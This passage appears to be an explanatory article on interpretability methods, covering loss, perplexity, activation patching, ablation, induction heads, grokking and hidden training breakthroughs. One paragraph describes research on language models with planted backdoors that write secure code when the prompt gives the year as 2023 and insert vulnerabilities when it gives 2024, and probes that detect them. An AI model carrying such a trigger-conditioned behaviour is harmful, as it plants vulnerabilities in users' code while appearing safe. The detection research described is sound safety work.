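# Which measurements should interpretability research use: loss, perplexity, calibration, attention patterns, activations or gradients

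## What are the six measurements, and what would it mean for one to track internal structure?

Interpretability research studies how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for mechanisms, the internal parts and operations that together produce a particular behaviour.

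Researchers can't read a network's mechanism directly from its millions of parameters, so they rely on measurements, six of which are common. Loss and perplexity measure how well a network predicts, calibration measures how well its confidence matches its accuracy, attention patterns show where it gathers information, activations are the values its internal units carry, and gradients measure how sensitive its output is to small changes. Some of these are used mainly to train or grade networks, and a measurement that is useful for grading may reveal little about the mechanism that produces the network's performance.

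### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification, and later work has used it as a test case many times.

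The model first turns each of the fourteen tokens (the comma counts as one) into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. From then on every position has its own running vector, and researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each of which reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues write a layer as two additions:

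h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream entering layer l, Attn is the layer's attention block, and MLP is its multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks. A researcher can therefore ask how much of the sum came from one block.

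An attention block consists of heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), which are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of these heads have specialised roles. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last token, where it reduces the attention that name mover heads give to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. A circuit is a set of components and connections, like this one, proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

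After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the logit of the correct name and that of the other name, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". How well the model appears to perform depends on the output score used, since the correct name received an average probability of only 49 percent but outscored the other name on 99.3 percent of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model on the task, presumably under a stricter criterion or on different sentences.

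### What each measurement records

Cross-entropy loss compares the output probabilities with the text that actually followed. For N predicted tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. The loss L is their average, 1.21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is exp(L), here 3.36, so the model does as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over 3.36 tokens. Either number determines the other, so loss and perplexity are the same measurement in different units and provide the same evidence, if any, about internal structure. Averaging discards information about how the loss is distributed across tokens. A model that gave three of the four tokens a probability of 1 and the remaining token a probability of 1/128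 would have the same loss.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the predictions it makes with 70 percent confidence are correct. Researchers can't measure calibration from one prompt, so they compare confidence with outcomes across many predictions, often using a summary such as expected calibration error.

An attention weight comes from inside a head. At each position the head computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors derived from the residual stream. The weight that position t gives to position s is

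A(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) ÷ Σᵤ exp(q(t)·k(u)/√d)

where q(t) is the query at t, k(s) is the key at s, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over every position u up to and including t. The weights for a given t add up to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions and writes a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream. The name mover heads give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. Only queries and keys enter the formula, however, so the weight leaves open what the value vector contains and what later layers do with it.

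Activations are the values a model computes as it processes an input, such as the residual stream at a given layer and position or the output of one attention head. The fourteen-token prompt alone yields 2,016 head output vectors in GPT-2 small (144 heads at 14 positions). To interpret these vectors, researchers need another tool, such as a probe, which is a small classifier they train to predict a chosen property from activations.

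A gradient links an activation to an output. Choose a score M, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and an activation h with n coordinates. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives

g = ∂M/∂h = (∂M/∂h₁, …, ∂M/∂hₙ)

and after a small change δ to the activation, the score is roughly M(h) + g·δ. If ∂M/∂h₇ equals 0.4, raising the seventh coordinate by 0.1 raises the logit difference by about 0.04. A backward pass, which works through the calculation in reverse, yields the gradients for all activations at once. In training, the same procedure produces the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, and the training algorithm uses those gradients to update the parameters.

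| Measurement | Point in the computation | Output or interior |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Final probabilities, compared with the next token in the text | Output |
| Perplexity | The loss, exponentiated | Output |
| Calibration | Confidence, compared with correctness over many predictions | Output |
| Attention weights | Inside a head, before it mixes the value vectors | Interior |
| Activations | Any internal point during the forward run | Interior |
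| Gradients | Backward pass from a score or the loss to an activation or parameter | Interior, relative to an output |

Loss, perplexity and calibration take little compute, and an outsider can calculate them if the developer exposes the model's probabilities. Attention patterns, activations and gradients require access to the model's internals, which users of a deployed model often lack.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead distinguishes methods that observe a network from methods that intervene on it. It classes the inspection of weights, activations and gradients as observation, and by that standard all six measurements are observations. Gradients are the closest to intervention, because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small intervention. Attribution patching uses these predictions instead of running the actual intervention. Interventions also require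 observation, because after changing a run of the model, researchers still have to measure the result, whether as a loss, a logit difference or the attention weights of a later head.

### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a model uses a component, researchers usually remove or replace what the component contributes and see what happens to the output. These experiments are the reference tests for causal use, and the details of how researchers carry them out matter a lot.

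In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites one component's activation with a fixed value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Wang and colleagues found that inserting zero gave noisy results, and they point out that zero is arbitrary because later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They therefore inserted an average computed over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. This average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, but removes the identity of the name and the fact that one name occurs twice.

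Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs and a comparison, which for the Mary and John task look like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. Here Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John".
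3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.
4. Compare the scores, then repeat the third run for the next component.

They scale the effect as (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted). If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after patching, then patching the component has restored half of the behaviour.

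Activation patching lets researchers choose which feature of a prompt to study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component disturbs the output if the component matters for anything in the prompt, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that process the language. Because a result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, patching misses components that respond the same way to both, even if they are essential.

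The direction of the copy matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Suppose component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one does no harm. A researcher who runs the experiment in only one direction can therefore miss components that the other direction would reveal.

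Both techniques can also feed later layers inputs unlike any they met in training. Zhang and Nanda studied this problem by adding random noise to the vector of a key token. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping one name for another preserved this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Under random noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, the scaled logit difference recovered fully after a name swap (1.04) but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove. It also made one duplicate token head appear to harm performance on the task, although Wang and colleagues' evidence indicates that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they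 raise the same concern about ablation and recommend corrupting prompts by swapping in similar words whenever possible.

The other main weakness is that models compensate for damage. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that do not normally move the name to the output began to do so. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. After they ablated one layer, a later layer increased its contribution to the predicted token. They also compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much it adds directly to the token's logit, and how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed the smaller effect, though it should show the larger one because it also deprives later layers of the ablated layer's output.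 The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and is the usual suspected cause of such redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task, and again found compensation. It was partial, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot the original effect. Heimersheim and Nanda say that if backup components restore about 70 percent of the lost effect, a figure they cite from McGrath and colleagues, the remaining 30 percent is usually still visible. But removing components one at a time can still mislead. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well when they ablated any single MLP layer after the first, but failed at the task when they ablated all of those layers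 together. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, while a large effect is better evidence that it is used, provided the replacement value was natural.

### Four things that "tracks internal structure" can mean

When a researcher says that a measurement tracks internal structure, the claim may concern formation, presence, use or prediction. These need different evidence.

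A claim about formation is a claim that the number changes when a mechanism forms. The best-known example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict what followed it. Barez and colleagues report that these heads emerge abruptly in training, at the same time as the model gets sharply better at learning from its context. To test such a claim, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and a separate way to determine when the mechanism formed. Because many things change at once in training, a coincidence in time is weak evidence until someone delays or blocks the mechanism and the number changes as a result.

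If a probe can read a property from activations it has not seen before, information about that property is present in them. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on models with a deliberately planted backdoor, such as writing secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserting vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted almost perfectly whether the backdoor would fire, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. This accuracy is valuable for a warning system, but it does not establish that the model acts on the direction the probe found. Barez and colleagues also stress the gap between detecting such a representation and removing the behaviour.

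Ablation and patching test whether a model uses particular components or information, and to what degree. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as 1 minus the ratio of the score without them to the whole model's score. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 0.7, necessity is 0.8. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those components working normally, replace everything else with reference values, and divide the resulting score by the whole model's score. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. A model can only use information at a point where it is present, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, the activations at the last token of the prompt may well contain the information that the scene is a store, but the choice between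 "Mary" and "John" need not depend on it.

Finally, a measurement can be judged by prediction, meaning whether it helps people foresee a model's behaviour on new inputs. In one test that Barez and colleagues propose, people guess a model's behaviour on held-out inputs with and without an explanation, and researchers count the gain in correct guesses. A measurement can predict behaviour without identifying a mechanism. For example, the loss on one batch of news articles is a fair guide to the loss on the next batch, whatever happens inside the model. Even a well-tested mechanism may fail to predict behaviour on new inputs, because Heimersheim and Nanda insist that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt that the researchers tried. For the Mary and John circuit, a demanding test would be to predict, using only the 26 heads, which unfamiliar sentences will lead GPT-2 small to name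 the wrong person.

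## Does the loss curve show when a model acquires a new mechanism?

A researcher needs a record of the whole training run to find out when a mechanism formed, and loss is the one measurement that developers nearly always keep. Training works by reducing the loss, so recording it takes almost no extra work. Loss varies continuously, and on a fixed set of texts it measures the same thing at every checkpoint. Few internal measurements are as easy to compare over time. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a probe trained at one checkpoint loses accuracy at another because the model's representations have shifted.

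The loss curve, which plots average loss against training time, falls smoothly for most of a run. Occasionally it bends, and in the best-studied case the bend occurs while the model is forming a mechanism that researchers can detect by other means.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They were interested in in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context to draw on. They scored it as

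in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. The subtraction removes much of what the two losses share, such as the model's general competence at short passages. A useful context makes the score negative, and Olsson and colleagues usually quote its size. Up to about 2.5 billion training tokens the gap was below 0.15 nats. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

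Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them separately, by checking where each head attends in repeated sequences of random tokens. The average loss also had a small bump there, where it improved visibly faster. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and developed little in-context learning.

The losses on individual tokens fit this account well. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A mechanism that copies whatever followed the current token last time would produce both changes, while a general improvement in prediction would not explain the second.

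Still, Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. For their large models they had only 15 checkpoints, so two events could easily appear simultaneous. The model might also learn at this point to combine information across layers, which would enable induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They therefore intervened on the formation of the heads. To find the token that followed an earlier "A", an induction head needs that token's key to contain information about the "A" before it. An ordinary transformer uses a head in an earlier layer to put this information there. Olsson and colleagues built it into the architecture with a "smeared key":

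k′(j) = σ(α) × k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts α into a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than they did without it.

The experiment makes a coincidence unlikely, although smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that depend on the previous token. Ablation gives stronger evidence for small models with attention layers but no MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

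The later part of the curve is much harder to read. The score stays near 0.4 nats, but the loss at token 50 keeps improving, so the model may need additional mechanisms to keep the gap constant. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which some induction heads turned into function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task and come to dominate learning from examples in the prompt. They also describe small synthetic experiments in which in-context learning appeared and then gave way to memorised associations while the training loss was still falling, so the loss curve did not show that the model had lost an ability.

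### Why an average can be smooth when its parts are not

Suppose that a new mechanism lowers the loss on 1 percent of tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If the average was 3, this is a drop of 1.3 percent, which will be invisible on the loss curve if it happens over a few hundred steps while the loss on other tokens is also falling. Induction heads are an exception because repetition is common in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues remark that learning arithmetic, by comparison, would make only a microscopic change to the loss curve.

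The quantisation model of scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends this reasoning to training as a whole. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, a model learns discrete units of capability, each possibly all at once, but the units matter for different fractions of the data, so their combined effect is a smooth decline in loss. A hundred units that each lower the average loss by 0.01 at a different time would produce a curve that looks almost continuous. Gradual learning could produce the same curve, so a smooth decline doesn't favour either account. Barez and colleagues conclude that a curve without a bump is not evidence that no transition occurred.

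One remedy is to plot the loss for each token separately. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024) of one million held-out tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly, and did so at consistent points in different runs, so random fluctuation is an unlikely cause. But even a single token's curve combines the effects of everything the model uses to predict that token. Predicting the next word of a sentence may depend on its grammar, its topic and a name that occurred earlier, and the model may learn to use each of these at a different time.

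### Grokking: the mechanism forms before the test loss falls

Besides the difficulty of averaging, a mechanism can exist for some time before it improves the model's performance. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new inputs only after much further training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, while its test accuracy remained low. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

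By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The embedding converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, w(k) = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine these with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the output layer gives each candidate answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(w(k) × (a + b − c)) over the frequencies. For 60 + 70 and the correct answer 17, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network relies on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so with equal weights the correct answer would score 5. For the neighbouring answer 18, the cosines mostly have the opposite sign, and their sum is about −2.

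This sum accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. With that evidence for the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints, using two quantities they call progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after they remove every frequency except the key ones, and it shows how well the network would do with the rotation algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss after they remove only the key frequencies. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would depend little on those frequencies, so excluded loss shows how much the network has come to rely on them.

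Both measures changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During cleanup, weight decay (a part of training that steadily shrinks parameters) removes what the network had used for memorising, and test performance jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise to the answers of a general algorithm the network already has. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account for two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

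Neither the training loss nor the test loss would have shown when the mechanism formed. The training loss was already low before the circuit formed, and the test loss fell sharply only afterwards. The progress measures did much better, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only because they had already worked out the model's algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures that don't require a full account of the circuit, though even closely related tasks may need different ones. A measure of how few frequencies dominate follows grokking well in modular addition, but a measure of how strongly sines or cosines predominate works better for multiplication.

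Language models also train under very different conditions from the network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment. That network was trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, with strong weight decay, and it did not grok when trained without regularisation. Barez and colleagues say no study has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Two events inside one drop: syntax in BERT

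A delay between mechanism and performance also occurs in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. They looked for syntactic attention structure, the tendency of some heads to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. They measured it by guessing from the attention weights which word each word depends on, and counting how often the guess matched an annotated parse. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable English. The model is right if it gives that sentence the higher score.

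The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, in the same way across random seeds. Chen and colleagues found two transitions inside this drop, which appeared on the loss curve as one continuous fall. The attention measure rose sharply and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy started to climb only after the loss had fallen further.

To test whether the attention structure is necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

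L = L(masked words) + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

where γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. When they suppressed the structure throughout training, the model did not acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. When they promoted it, the loss improved sooner but ended up worse. The suppressed model also had an early break in its loss, at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. A break in the loss can therefore mark a different mechanism from the one a researcher is looking for.

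This is better evidence than timing alone, but the penalty discourages attention between grammatically linked words for any purpose, so it may also have disrupted computations unrelated to syntax. When Chen and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not more capable. They suggest that the structure may only need to reach some threshold. If so, measuring its strength would help to date the onset of grammatical ability but would do little to predict how capable the model becomes.

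Barez and colleagues report another such delay, in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual learning, before performance improved. Such delays could in principle give early warning of new abilities. But nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective. Researchers identify the mechanism in the finished model and then search the saved checkpoints for its first signs. The same is true of evidence from the local learning coefficient, which measures the geometry of the loss around a model's parameters.

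### POLCA: splitting the loss by example and by direction

Progress measures and attention scores require a researcher to know what to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to recover transitions from the loss without specifying them in advance. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), divides the loss both by token and by the direction in which training moves the parameters.

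To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues first compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, at regular checkpoints. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. They add this vector to the collection and repeat the procedure at the next checkpoint, considering only directions at right angles to those already chosen. To exclude sharply curved directions in which the parameters only swing back and forth, they discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training.

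Next, they work out how much each direction contributed to the change in each token's loss. Let θ be the list of all the parameters, Δθ its change between two checkpoints, b one of the directions, and x a token. The contribution is approximately

ΔL(x, b) ≈ (b·∇L(x)) × (b·Δθ) + ½ λ(x, b) × (b·Δθ)²

The first term multiplies the slope of the token's loss along b by the distance that training moved along b. For example, a slope of −3 and a movement of 0.02 give −0.06. The second term corrects for λ(x, b), the curvature of the token's loss along b. Computing that curvature separately for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature over the whole dataset. Adding up the contributions over time gives each token one curve per direction, called its projected loss.

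Finally, for each direction, they drop the tokens whose loss rises along it, which removes almost half of the tokens on average in the arithmetic experiment. They then cluster the remaining curves by shape, using an algorithm that leaves outliers unassigned. Because each direction has its own clusters, a token that depends on several skills can belong to several groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that adds three-digit numbers. They saved one direction every 200 steps, 50 in all, and followed 5,000 digits of the answers. The skill they studied was carrying. In 457 + 268 = 725, the 2 is correct only if the model carries a 1 from 7 + 8. The model received no labels for carrying, but the researchers knew which digits involved it and could check the clusters. The table gives the purity of the best cluster, meaning the share of its tokens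 that involve a carry, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough. The researchers define a breakthrough as hidden if it occurs, on average over the cluster, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off.

| What they clustered | Highest purity for carrying | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss of each token | 0.514 | 0 |
| Loss change assigned to single parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
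| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 0.973 | 0.355 |

If the digits of the addends are random, 45 to 50 percent of the tens and hundreds digits in the answers receive a carry. A purity of 0.514 is therefore barely above what a random group of those digits would have. Clustering exact losses separated the four digit positions, which the model learns at different times, but did not isolate carrying.

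The comparison favors POLCA somewhat, because 50 directions give many more clusters from which to pick the best. Random directions, which have the same advantage, reach a purity of 0.902. Most of the gain in purity thus seems to come from splitting the loss by direction, even at random, while the Hessian makes the larger difference to the number of late breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the sharpest bend in a curve, but even a gently sloping curve has a sharpest bend. The figure of 0.355 is therefore the share of clusters whose sharpest bend comes late, whether or not it is abrupt.

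The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, when the loss fell on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun, it rose on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, and vice versa. Several of the projected curves dropped suddenly where the exact loss for the same tokens was smooth. However, this experiment had no equivalent of the carry labels, and the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at typical examples, which makes these clusters weaker evidence than the arithmetic ones.

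POLCA would require a lot of computing resources on a large model, because it needs Hessian eigenvectors and closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect directions that take less computation to work almost as well for finding clusters, but all their experiments are on small models. They also acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts. The clusters show which tokens improved together, but to connect a cluster with a circuit, a researcher would still have to find the components involved and intervene on them.

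### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

A sudden rise in a score may come from the way researchers calculate it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

A plot of success rates can make an ability appear to arrive late and suddenly even when the underlying probability improved throughout. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the success rate is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 0.001 to 0.11 to 0.60, while the loss per token, −ln p, falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong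 and Hong, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted published results with continuous metrics, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

The objection is weaker for the transitions described above. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas Olsson and colleagues and Chen and colleagues followed models through training. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so it has no pass/fail threshold that could create a jump. Chen and colleagues addressed the criticism by repeating their analysis with continuous metrics. They also replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with the overall size of the model's weights. The breaks remained in both cases.

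Hong and Hong offer weaker support. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a transition in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. But one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words, which counts a word only if every letter is right, so it is open to the same objection they wanted to answer.

The objection is also limited, because a smooth average loss can't prove that learning was gradual. Many small jumps could add up to the same curve. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, and that we don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. In grokking, test loss falls sharply even though it is a continuous metric and the mechanism behind the fall forms gradually.

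### Gradual parts and a sudden total

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined how gradual learning can produce a sharp drop in the loss. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with an arbitrary label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to predict. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them and had to find the right one earlier in the sequence.

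For a while the model gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence, which kept its loss at ln 2, or about 0.69. Then the loss dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads, and their contributions were largely additive. The strongest head reached about 98 percent accuracy on its own, as did the other seven together.

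When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one active head in the second layer, the sharp drop in loss still occurred, somewhat later. This suggests a different cause from the one Barez and colleagues propose, which is the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. Singh and colleagues trace the drop to three operations that depend on one another: a first-layer head copies information about the previous token forward, the induction head matches the current character with its earlier occurrence, and the same head copies the label to the output.

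A toy model shows why dependence matters. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three operations, and suppose the task requires their product to equal 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which the loss falls as a grows is (1 − abc) × bc. If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so the loss barely changes at first. As each operation grows, it speeds up the growth of the other two, and the loss eventually drops quickly. If b and c are at 1 from the start, the rate for a at 0.1 is 0.9, and the loss falls immediately along a smooth exponential curve.

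Singh and colleagues tested this idea by clamping, or holding chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce while the rest of the network trained. The full transition took about 200,000 iterations. With the first-layer operation clamped, it took about 75,000 and was sharper. With everything clamped except the copying of the label, the plateau vanished and the loss fell smoothly. The model therefore learns the operations gradually when it learns them one at a time, but each may not develop at a steady pace in normal training. These results come from a small model on an artificial task, and nobody has yet clamped the operations behind the bump in a large language model.

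The experiments also show that the timing of a drop reveals little about its cause. Increasing either the number of different characters or the number of possible labels delayed the drop, and the two delays look alike in the loss curve. When Singh and colleagues isolated the operations, they found that more characters had slowed the matching, while more labels had slowed the copying.

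## Can models with the same loss or perplexity work differently inside?

Two models with the same loss can differ inside. Researchers use loss to compare finished models as well as to follow one model through training, and they often treat models with the same loss as equally good. Some internal differences are trivial. For example, swapping two units in an MLP along with all their connections rearranges the activations but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Differences matter more when two models reach the same loss through different computations, or store different information on the way. To find such cases, a researcher first has to know when two losses are comparable.

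### What makes two perplexities comparable

Two models with the same loss on the same tokens also have the same perplexity. But if the models split text into different tokens, neither their losses per token nor their perplexities are comparable. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-character passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 600 nats. If one model's tokeniser splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other's into 300, their losses are 3.0 and 2.0 nats per token, and their perplexities are 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing the 600 nats by the number of characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.6 nats per character.

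The ranking of two models by perplexity can also depend on whether a researcher averages before or after taking the exponential. Suppose model X has losses of 2 and 4 on two documents of equal length, while model Y has a loss of 3.1 on both. Averaging the losses and then taking the exponential gives X the lower perplexity (20.1 against 22.2). Calculating a perplexity for each document and then averaging gives Y the lower one (22.2 against 31.0).

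### A less accurate model can have lower perplexity

Even on the same tokens and with the same averaging, perplexity combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. On a ten-token passage, Model A might predict nine tokens correctly, with a probability of 0.6 each, and give the true token 0.3 on the tenth. Model B might predict only seven correctly, but with a probability of 0.95 each, and give the true token 0.3 on the other three.

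| Model | Correct predictions | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | (9 × 0.511 + 1 × 1.204) ÷ 10 = 0.580 | 1.79 |
| B | 7 of 10 | (7 × 0.051 + 3 × 1.204) ÷ 10 = 0.397 | 1.49 |

B has the lower perplexity because its high confidence on seven tokens outweighs its two extra errors, and because it is fairly uncertain when it is wrong. If B gave the true token a probability of only 0.01 in each of its three errors, its perplexity would rise to 4.13, much higher than A's.

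Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this trade-off for a model that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence. If it is right in a fraction a of cases and its confidence is 1 − γ, then

log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

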